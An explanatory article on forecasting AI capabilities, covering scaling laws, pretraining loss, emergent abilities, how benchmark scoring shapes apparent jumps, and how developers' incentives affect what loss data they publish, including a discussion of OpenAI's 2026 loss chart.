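# Forecasting AI capabilities before they appear, and how developers' incentives shape the forecasts

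## What does it mean to forecast an AI capability?

Capability forecasting means predicting what an artificial intelligence (AI) system will be able to do before anyone has built or tested it. Forecasters include staff at the companies and laboratories that train the most advanced models (developers), academics, independent evaluators, economists and entrants in forecasting tournaments. Some fit formulas to past training runs, while others extend a trend in test scores or give a considered judgement. The formulas work well for one broad measure of a language model's quality. People usually want to know whether a model could do specific tasks, such as breaking into a bank's computers, and this is much harder to predict, even for a model that does well on the broad measure.

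### How developers make a model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. Its abilities come from training and are not written in by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, explains that an algorithm adjusts the numbers to reduce the model's mistakes on examples, and useful patterns form inside the network along the way.

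Pretraining is the first stage. The model works through a very large body of text and learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers then measure its average error on text they held back. This is the pretraining loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of tokens in the held-back text, and $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss means better prediction. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and a model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this loss log-perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, writes that pretraining amounts to training a compressor, because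 text that a model predicts well takes less space to store. He says most other techniques harness the intelligence that pretraining produces.

Those other techniques make up post-training, which turns the raw predictor into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to good attempts. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) lists solving science problems and writing code among the things models learn at this stage. Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that the pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. This omission matters more than it used to, since Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the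 time of use. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that the loss therefore misses "at least half the picture".

### Abilities, scores and usefulness

A capability is something an AI system can do when competent people prompt, equip and test it, whether or not anyone has done so yet. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a similar definition from the philosophical literature: a system has a capability to do something if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The paper also distinguishes competence (having the ability) from performance (showing it on a given occasion).

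A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks a capability, because the tester may have worded the request badly or withheld a tool. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) gives the example of a calculator app, which improves a system's arithmetic without changing the underlying model. Elicitation means using prompts, tools and further training to bring out what a model can do. Its results depend on the tester's skill, which makes it very hard to establish that a capability is absent.

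A claim that a model does something "reliably" also needs to specify the range of inputs it covers. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) suggests writing claims in the form $f|_A \approx g$, meaning that the model $f$ behaves like the ability $g$ over a stated set of inputs $A$. For example, a model that adds three-digit numbers correctly but fails at ten digits can add only over the narrower domain. Someone who predicts that models "will be able to do accounting" has predicted little unless they also specify the domain.

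In practice most people read capabilities off benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a score on it is easy to compare and easy to overread. *Position* (2025), a paper calling for a theory of capability, complains that evaluators treat scores as measurements of capability without specifying what capability means, so that nobody can tell which abilities a higher score reflects. Two newer measures try to get away from single tests:

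- A capabilities index is one score estimated from many benchmarks. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, about 154, with an uncertainty range of roughly 152 to 158. The number has meaning only beside other models' numbers. Anthropic computes its own version, the AECI.
- A time horizon is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026) discusses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That does not mean the model works for nearly five hours. It means the model succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person that long.

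Usefulness in real work is a further step. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the finding that pre-release test results do not reliably predict practical value or risk. Tests often seem to overstate usefulness because real tasks involve unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems that the test designers left out. Tests can also understate it, when testers elicit a model's abilities poorly and a skilled user later gets better results.

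### Four predictions that share a name

People use the word "forecast" for at least four kinds of prediction about AI, and success at one is poor evidence of success at the others.

Developers most often want to know how good a planned model will be on average. They train a series of smaller models and fit a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to computing power, data and model size. They then use the formula to predict the loss of a much larger model that does not exist yet. Kaplan mentions using the loss this way, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The forecast is a single number that does not specify which skills the model will have.

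Predicting whether a model will have a specific ability is a different task. Researchers call it emergence when a measured ability appears abruptly as models grow or train longer, and *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) describes an attempt to predict when one such ability would appear. The ability comes from induction heads, small mechanisms inside a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. The experimenters watched each training run for a precursor mechanism and used it to predict when the induction heads would form. To measure false alarms, they also trained models that could not develop the ability. In simple artificial languages, the precursor gave no false alarms in ten such runs. In a language designed to mislead the forecast, where the precursor was useful for its own sake, it gave false alarms in all ten. Only a combined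 signal passed both tests. The method also requires a forecaster to know beforehand which ability to look for and which mechanism comes before it.

A third group of forecasters asks when any model, from any developer, will cross some threshold. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), the forecasters were AI models. GPT-5.4, the most optimistic of them, predicted that the best score without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, would rise from 56.8% to 74% by October 2027. Forecasts like this are valuable because people can check them against criteria written down in advance. The later decision about how a question turned out is called its resolution. Tournament organisers put such questions to experts and to superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, usually on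 geopolitics. Researchers can check statistical methods sooner with a backtest, in which they fit a method to earlier data only and use it to predict later data they already have. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues backtested six methods in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). Some predicted agents' benchmark scores directly from computing power or release date, and others used an intermediate measure of general ability.

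The last kind of forecast is about AI's effects. Bengio and colleagues report that economists disagree widely about how AI will affect employment. Some expect new jobs to offset the lost ones, while others think widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. Economists who agree about what models will be able to do in 2030 could still disagree about these effects, because they also depend on how fast firms adopt the technology and what displaced workers do next.

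These predictions are easy to confuse. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" as OpenAI's models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The loss figure is given to two decimal places, but the phrase attached to it is too vague for anyone to determine whether the prediction came true. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, who responded to OpenAI's loss chart by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

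### Predictability and surprise

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had already described the tension behind Yudkowsky's complaint at length in a well-known paper from February 2022, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. They argued that such models are highly predictable in general but highly unpredictable in particulars, and they broke this thesis into four claims.

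The first is smooth, general improvement. If a developer scales up model size, data and computing power in the right proportions, the loss falls along a predictable curve. By 2022, researchers had measured this pattern well over several orders of magnitude. The claim that a lower loss goes with better results on useful tasks is weaker. Ganguli and colleagues say only that it holds on average, and at one point they describe the correlation as loose.

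Specific abilities can appear abruptly. Examples come from arithmetic, language understanding and programming, where larger models suddenly managed tasks on which smaller models had barely improved. A smooth loss curve can hide such a jump because the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions. If one token in a million tests a certain skill, and the model's loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0, the overall loss falls by 0.000005, which is too small to notice on a chart.

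Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages because single data points vary far more than broad averages. The comparison explains well how the first two claims can both hold, but it is misleading in one respect. An unusually hot day passes and leaves the season much as it was, whereas an ability that appears in a model usually stays, and later models tend to have it too.

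The third claim concerns open-ended inputs. People can ask a language model anything, so whole areas of competence may stay unknown until somebody asks about them. As an illustration, the group had language models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task they think no language model should perform. They used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and compared the models with COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program with a record of inaccuracy and racial bias. Their largest model reached 63% accuracy, against 66% for COMPAS. When the prompt included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones (the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92). Accuracy rose gradually with model size in this experiment. The ability was a surprise only because nobody had thought to test for it, and a better formula would not have helped.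 The comparison with weather forecasting fails here, since a meteorologist knows in advance that the question will be about rain and temperature.

Outputs are also open-ended. Even when the model, topic and wording are fixed, a developer cannot predict what the model will write. When asked for something offensive, an Anthropic assistant instead listed offences by other AI systems and got some details wrong. Toxic language, by contrast, increased smoothly with model size, which shows that a predictable trend can still be harmful.

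In 2022 the group had three published examples of abrupt jumps and an impression, which they labelled anecdotal, that such jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are "not especially rare". They asked for a systematic study and for leading indicators. Anthropic's short memo for policymakers, also titled *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), states more flatly that individual capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". Other researchers took up the distinction. For instance, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) has a formal model in which measured performance rises continuously while capabilities may emerge abruptly. However, the evidence for the thesis came from models of the GPT-3 generation, before post-training became as important as it is now, and the thesis is best read as a hypothesis about where prediction fails.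 The unpredictable part might shrink with better measurements or grow with post-training.

### Who relies on the forecasts

Developers have the most immediate use for capability forecasts. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company would like some idea of what it will get before it spends the money. It also needs to know which safeguards to prepare before the model is finished, because they take time to build. In 2025, several developers added protections to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

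Investors and suppliers commit money even earlier. Companies have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres, in effect betting that more computing power will keep producing better models. The part of the 2022 thesis about predictability supports that bet. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that scaling laws "de-risk" investment because a developer can estimate a model's cost and general quality.

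Governments are in a worse position, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Officials who act early may entrench rules that do not work, and the harm may arrive first if they wait for conclusive evidence. A forecast they could trust would give them some of that evidence in advance, but the developers employ the people best placed to make one.

A developer knows how large its next training run will be, what data and methods it will use, and how the small trial runs went. Often it already has a stronger model than any it has released. Outsiders see little of this. Kaplan acknowledges that labs rarely share their loss data, and Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside them. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026)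 analysed OpenAI's loss trend for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. They could do so only because OpenAI had just published figures for 13 of its models.

The same company has a stake in what people believe about its next model. It sells models, raises money on their promise and faces regulation over their dangers. Ganguli and colleagues also list scientific ambition and prestige among developers' motives. Disclosure can also help competitors. Pachocki wrote that publishing the loss figures gave them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let the evaluators see confidential material, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative because, it said, that evidence could speed up other developers. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about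 risk. Anthropic's reason may well be sound, but readers can't check it without access to the evidence. A developer also has some control over the outcome it forecasts, unlike a meteorologist, because it decides how large the next model will be, when to train it and whether outsiders can test it.

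## Can a model's training loss be predicted before it is trained?

A developer can often predict a planned model's pretraining loss accurately if it trains that model the same way as the smaller models used to make the prediction. Predicting the loss the developer will reach in three years is much harder, because its training methods will have changed by then.

### The formula

A common scaling law for computing power is

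$$L = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss and $C$ is the compute, the number of arithmetic operations in the training run. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain however much compute the developer used. Nobody can fully predict text (a sentence that begins "My sister's name is" can go on in thousands of ways), so even an ideal model would have some loss. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often interpret $E$ as the entropy of natural text. The other term, $A\,C^{-\alpha}$, is the part of the loss that more compute can reduce. $A$ sets its size, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows.

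Subtracting $E$ and taking logarithms turns the curve into a straight line, which is easy to extend:

$$\log(L-E) = \log A - \alpha \log C$$

The exponent is small. If $\alpha = 0.05$, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a cut of about 11%. A thousand times the compute cuts it by about 29%, and halving it takes $2^{20}$ times the compute, or roughly a million. The total loss falls by a smaller percentage. If a model has a loss of 1.5 and $E$ is 0.5, ten times the compute lowers the loss to about 1.39, a drop of about 7%.

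Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues established this way of forecasting for language models in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). (Kaplan, now at Anthropic, was then at Johns Hopkins University and OpenAI.) They found that the loss followed a power law in model size, in dataset size and in compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width made little difference within a wide range, which helps forecasters a great deal because it leaves them few quantities to track.

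Their formula had no constant $E$, which later researchers added because it improved the fit. This affects the worked example because its exponent of 0.05 comes mostly from formulas without $E$. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys published exponents and finds that nearly all studies report about 0.05 when they fit a pure power law. If the true curve has a floor, the reducible part of the loss must shrink faster than that exponent implies to produce the same measured losses.

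Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) split the reducible part in two. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) explains their formula term by term. In slightly different notation, it is

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A_N}{N^{a}} + \frac{A_D}{D^{b}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable numbers in the network (its parameters) and $D$ is the number of training tokens. The term in $N$ is the error that comes from using a network of limited size, and the term in $D$ is the error that comes from training it on a limited sample. The factor of 6 counts the arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and saw about 300 billion tokens, which gives $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

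For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens, so one combination of model size and data gives the lowest loss. With that combination, both error terms shrink at the same rate as compute grows, and the formula reduces to the simpler one above with $\alpha = ab/(a+b)$. The simpler formula therefore assumes that the developer divides its compute between model size and data by a consistent rule.

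Researchers have disagreed about how to divide training compute between model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended very large models and relatively modest amounts of data. They found that the best model size grew as $C^{0.73}$, where $C$ is compute, so a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.4 times larger and use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues later recommended using more data relative to model size. Both groups found smooth curves, but a developer who followed the 2020 advice would have extrapolated along a curve with higher loss than the best achievable one.

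### From small runs to GPT-4

To make a forecast, a developer first chooses a recipe, which includes the network's design, the mixture of training data, the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and the rules for changing the settings as models grow. The developer trains every small model with that recipe, varying only the scale, and tests them all on the same held-out text. The developer then fits their losses to estimate $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ for the planned run.

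OpenAI's best-known success with this method was GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve with an irreducible term to the losses of models that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any partial results. The test text came from OpenAI's internal codebase, which the company had kept out of the training data so the model could not memorise it. The final loss was very close to the prediction.

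OpenAI wanted to predict GPT-4's loss before training it for a practical reason. A developer cannot afford to train a model that large several times to find the best settings, so it has to tune small models and trust that the results carry over. A reliable prediction can also reveal faults, because if a run's loss ends up well above the predicted value, something has probably gone wrong.

The GPT-4 prediction is good evidence, with some reservations. OpenAI published it after it had come true, and a developer whose forecast had failed might well not have published it. OpenAI also released a chart without the fitted values. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* recovers the points from the chart with image-recognition software and finds that the smallest run used about a ten-billionth of GPT-4's compute.

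That wide range matters because different curves can fit the same small runs. Suppose one model has a loss of 1.00 and another, trained with ten times the compute, has a loss of 0.89. A pure power law with an exponent of 0.05 fits both points, and so does a curve with a floor of 0.5 and an exponent of about 0.107. At ten thousand times the first model's compute, the pure power law gives a loss of 0.63 and the curve with a floor gives 0.69. In practice a developer has more than two points, but the losses of small models are far above the floor, so they give little information about where it is.

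### What the fit takes for granted

The forecast for GPT-4 worked because OpenAI held almost everything but scale constant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats a scaling law as a local empirical model because its slope can differ between experimental regimes. A new optimizer can also shift the whole curve. The survey of exponents mentions experiments in which newer optimizers, such as Muon and Shampoo, reached the same result with 1.3 to 1.4 times less compute than the standard one. At an exponent of 0.05, that saving is equivalent to a cut of less than 2% in the reducible loss, but dozens of such changes add up over several years.

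Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the total gain from better data and better models. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of the two. By 2025, better data had cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better models had cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them seems roughly right. This gives a combined factor of about 44, or about 1.9 a year.

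These runs were very small, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less. They also think the compute savings understate the value of the work on models, much of which went into making huge training runs possible. Without that work, runs at that scale break down or become too slow to finish, and curves fitted to small models would be useless.

Patel and Han compared their models on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by loss. They considered it invalid to score models on the same text when the models had learned from different data, since a model will do better on text that resembles its training data whether or not it is better in general. A scaling law avoids this problem by keeping both the training data and the test text the same from the smallest run to the largest. A chart of one company's models over several years can keep only the test text the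 same.

### OpenAI's losses from 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published such a chart. Pachocki, who wants developers to agree on common limits tied partly to this measure, gave the losses of 13 base models (models as they stand after pretraining) on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the recent models are below 0.8. In terms of probability, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a chance of about 37%, GPT-4 about 40%, and a model at 0.8 about 45%. (These are geometric means, $e^{-L}$.)

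Most of the fall in loss since GPT-4 happened in a single year. Mowshowitz points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. An unreleased internal model has a lower loss still.

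Two days later, in their analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the chart, leaving out the internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain because few models came out after the break. METR has since put it at roughly four to ten, depending on the method of fitting, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll. Even if the ratio was four, a forecast made by extending the old line would have been far off. Extending that line gives a fall of less than 0.02 in the nine months after the break, and the actual fall was about 0.12.

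The chart plots losses against dates, so it does not show a scaling law. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute. Without that plot, outsiders cannot tell which models improved because they were bigger and which improved because OpenAI had learned to train them better.

### Why the loss began to fall faster

Under a scaling law, if a developer keeps the same training recipe and increases its compute by the same factor each year, the reducible loss shrinks by the same percentage each year, so the yearly falls get smaller. The measured falls instead got larger, which implies faster growth in compute, a better recipe or a measurement error.

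Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects a measurement fault. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and he also mentions a worry about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. OpenAI moved to a tokenizer with a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for the change. A larger vocabulary generally means fewer and longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.90 on a passage of 250 tokens, which makes a total loss of 225. If a new tokenizer cuts the same passage into 225 tokens, an equally good model will have the same total loss but an average of 1.00.

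An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore have made the models from GPT-4o onwards look worse than they were. It could have hidden real progress between 2023 and 2025 and so exaggerated the contrast with 2026. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had switched again, to a tokenizer with shorter tokens.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. This is less of a problem because OpenAI scored every model on the same text, so an oddity in that text would tend to shift all 13 losses together. A bias towards newer models would be more serious. Ord has argued that recent models train with more focus on code, so a test on code favours them. Patel and Han avoided comparing losses for the same reason.

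Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives some evidence against Ord's objection. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, correcting for their tokenizers. He used web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all more recent than the models' training data. The losses on the three were strongly correlated, so a model that predicted code well usually predicted the rest well. But his models ranged from 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and such large differences in size would almost guarantee a strong correlation. His results are still consistent with a bias of a few hundredths on one company's code, which is a large share of the fall in question. Measurement seems unlikely to account for the whole bend, though it may well account for some of it.

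A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had fallen behind and then caught up. The pseudonymous forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the "null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw says it was widely understood that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, then described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research producing results at once. With the problems solved, the company could apply the accumulated improvements and use computing power it could not use before. Outsiders estimate that very large training runs take three to four months, so the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 would have been long enough for another one.

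A rough calculation supports gw. Define effective compute as the compute that the old recipe would have needed to reach the same loss. If it grows by a factor $g$ each year, the loss falls at a yearly rate of

$$\alpha\,(L-E)\,\ln g$$

With an exponent of 0.05, no floor and a loss of 0.9, a fall of 0.022 a year corresponds to $g \approx 1.6$, and a fall of 0.156 a year to $g \approx 32$. (The curve with a floor of 0.5 gives about 1.7 and 39.) The earlier figure is surprisingly low, because Patel and Han estimate that public recipes alone were improving by a factor of about 1.9 a year, before counting any growth in computing power. So OpenAI's base models seem to have improved more slowly than they could have, perhaps because some runs failed or because OpenAI preferred smaller models that were cheaper to serve.

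Over the whole period from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to November 2026, a fall from 0.91 to 0.80 corresponds to a factor of about 2 a year. If the newest model is at 0.75, the factor is nearly 3, but neither rate is extraordinary. The exponent comes from experiments on other text, so these numbers are only order-of-magnitude estimates, though they fit a stall followed by a recovery quite well.

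The more consequential possibility is that AI systems have begun to speed up the research. They could plausibly do this by finding better training data. Patel and Han cite AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training data look like things automated researchers could find by training small models on different data and seeing which does best. An AI system that ran thousands of such trials could improve the training recipe quickly.

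The timing counts against AI help as an explanation of the bend itself. A large model released in February or March 2026 must have started training around late 2025, using a recipe from even earlier research, when AI assistants were much weaker. The assistants could have contributed more to models released later in 2026. The two explanations are also compatible, since AI help may be part of how OpenAI cleared its backlog.

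Evidence from other developers should help separate these explanations. A backlog at OpenAI would not affect its competitors, whereas most leading developers have strong AI assistants of their own. Anthropic released its own loss curve on 4 December, in Kaplan's article. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly. METR adds that part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat. This is roughly what we would expect if OpenAI had a backlog and both companies shared some smaller acceleration. However, two curves are weak evidence, and broad capabilities indices show no matching acceleration.

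The two companies' loss curves also can't be compared directly, because the companies used different test data and different tokenizers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Researchers can correct for the tokenizers by measuring loss per character, but correcting for the test data would require the companies to score their models on a shared set.

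For now, the backlog looks like the best explanation for the timing of the bend, but what will happen next is much less clear. A company that is catching up should slow down once it has used its spare compute and stored-up ideas, while AI-assisted research could keep the loss falling fast or make it fall faster. At the 2026 rate, the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.70, the top of the range where Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities, in about eight months. At the earlier rate, this would take four and a half years.

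OpenAI's staff may have predicted the final loss of each of these models soon after its run began, as they did for GPT-4. Those predictions would not have helped anyone foresee the bend, because each was based on a recipe that OpenAI already had. Even a scaling law that holds very well within a recipe can fail to predict how fast recipes improve. To predict that, a forecaster has to predict the progress of research, including how much of it AI systems will do.

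## Does the loss reveal which abilities a model will have?

The loss predicts a model's abilities only roughly. If a developer keeps its data and methods the same, a model with a lower loss will usually do better on most tests, but the loss predicts poorly which particular tasks the model can do. Since developers began using reinforcement learning on a large scale, some models with a lower loss have been weaker overall than models with a higher loss.

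### Abrupt jumps in older models

Ganguli and colleagues took one of their examples from GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in several sizes. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added two three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The version with 13 billion parameters was right 8% of the time, and the largest, with 175 billion, was right 80% of the time. Someone who had tested only the small versions would have had almost nothing to extrapolate from.

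DeepMind's Gopher models made a similar jump on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many academic and professional subjects. Random guessing scores 25%. Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters stayed under 30%, and the full model, with 280 billion, reached 60%. The remaining example, a series of program-writing models from Google, shows a smaller jump. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem hardly changed as the model grew a hundredfold, then rose from 6% to 13% when its size roughly doubled.

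Charts of these results make the jumps look more sudden than the evidence warrants, because they include so few models. OpenAI trained no version of GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so nobody can tell from the data whether the ability to add appeared all at once or developed gradually between those sizes.

### How scoring can produce a jump

Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of such cases and called them emergent abilities. They defined these as abilities that larger models have but smaller models lack, so extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them.

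Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied that many of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. Under exact-match scoring, a model gets credit only if the whole answer is right. When they rescored arithmetic by GPT-3 models with a measure that gives credit for nearly right answers, the improvement looked much smoother. They also found that most reported emergent abilities on one large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice grade.

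For example, if an answer takes ten steps that must all be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole answer succeeds with probability $p^{10}$. The loss on each step is $-\log p$, as in the formula for pretraining loss.

| Chance that each step is right | Loss per step | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | about 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% |
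| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% |

The weakest of these models gets half its steps right, but it would most likely score zero on a set of a hundred questions. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts the score only to 11%. The smaller improvement from 0.9 to 0.99 lifts it from 35% to 90%.

The effect is weaker for GPT-3's addition, since the answers have only three or four digits. If every answer had three digits and the model had the same independent chance of getting each digit right, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits correct. Guessing would get 10% of digits right. Digit accuracy would therefore rise fairly steadily, although the last part of the rise would still be steep. So exact-match scoring probably accounts for much of this jump, including the long flat stretch at the start.

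Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a score can jump without a jump inside the model, but users often need the whole answer to be correct. A program with one wrong line in ten may not run, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. For these users, the model does go from useless to useful over a short range of sizes. Multiplying the chances of getting each part right explains this change, but doesn't make it matter less.

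In principle, forecasters could use the same arithmetic by extrapolating the smooth per-step measure and raising it to the tenth power, but this magnifies small errors. If a forecaster expects each step to succeed with probability 0.95, give or take 0.03, the central forecast for the whole answer is 60%, but the range runs from 43% to 82%. For a task of a hundred steps, the range would run from almost zero to 13%.

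Steps are also rarely independent. *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, a talk published by the AI safety research group FAR.AI, deals with this by using conditional probabilities. If $G_i$ means that the model does step $i$ well enough, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(G_i \mid G_1, \dots, G_{i-1})$$

Two models that each get half of all steps right can differ widely in how many ten-step problems they solve. One has an even chance at every step and solves about 0.1% of the problems. The other gets every step right on half of the problems and every step wrong on the rest, so it solves 50%. A forecaster who knows only the average success per step cannot tell these models apart. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk also doesn't specify how a "step" corresponds to the tokens a model writes, and anyone making a practical forecast would have to work that out.

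### Multiple-choice scores

Compounding steps cannot explain Gopher's result on MMLU, because each answer is a single choice. Wei and colleagues had already found scoring to be an incomplete explanation for emergence, because they also saw jumps on tasks where the model only has to pick a category.

In 2024, Schaeffer and a different group of colleagues examined how researchers turn a model's probabilities into a multiple-choice score. The usual procedure converts the loss on each option into a probability, discards everything except the options, and rescales their probabilities to add up to one. The option with the highest probability counts as the model's choice, which scores 1 if correct and 0 if not. The relationship between computing power and the result weakens over these steps.

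Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict from the loss because they also depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Suppose the correct answer is A, and a small model gives A a probability of 0.04 and B 0.05. A larger model gives A 0.08 and B 0.10. The probability of the right answer has doubled, but the model still picks B and scores zero. If the next model gives A 0.08 and B 0.07, the score rises from 0 to 1 even though the probability of the right answer hasn't changed.

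So to predict the score, a forecaster needs to know how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change as models grow. The loss doesn't measure this, because its formula contains only the probability of the token that actually came next. Two models can assign that token the same probability but distribute the rest differently among the other tokens.

### Why the training data matters

The loss is most informative when a developer holds the training text, the tokenizer and the network's design fixed. Models of different sizes that reach the same loss then get about the same scores on a range of tasks. On some tasks, models do no better than guessing until the loss falls below a certain value, and they improve from there. This happens even with scoring that gives partial credit, so Schaeffer's 2023 explanation does not cover every case.

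A developer that can predict the loss of its next model could check which known thresholds of this kind the model will pass. But researchers have found these thresholds by testing models on both sides of them. The threshold is therefore unknown for an ability that no model has yet, which is when people most want a forecast.

The relationship between loss and ability also fails to hold when the training data changes. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same design on the same sources, including web text, code and mathematics, but in different proportions. With equal computing power, the two series got different scores on tests of commonsense and reasoning. The group then compared publicly available models by their loss on text from the tests themselves, corrected for differences in tokenizers, and found that models with the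 same loss still got different scores.

Their remedy is to stop treating all tokens as equally important. The ordinary loss is a plain average, whereas they use a weighted one:

$$L_w = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} w_i \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $N$ is the number of characters in the text, and the weight $w_i$ is large for tokens that matter to the ability being predicted. In a solution to an arithmetic problem, for example, the digits of an intermediate result might get more weight than the words around them. An S-shaped curve then converts the weighted loss into a predicted score. Ge and colleagues fitted the weights and the curve with only 550 examples of text and the results of more than 50 public models. They used the smaller models in each series to predict the scores of the larger ones. They report squared errors on the order of 0.001 across six benchmarks, so a typical prediction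 was off by about three percentage points.

This partly addresses the problem that Ganguli and colleagues described, where a large change on a few tokens barely affects the average. However, the method learns which tokens matter from the scores of existing models. It could help a developer predict how much the next model will improve at something current models already do a little, but it provides no weights for an ability that nobody has observed.

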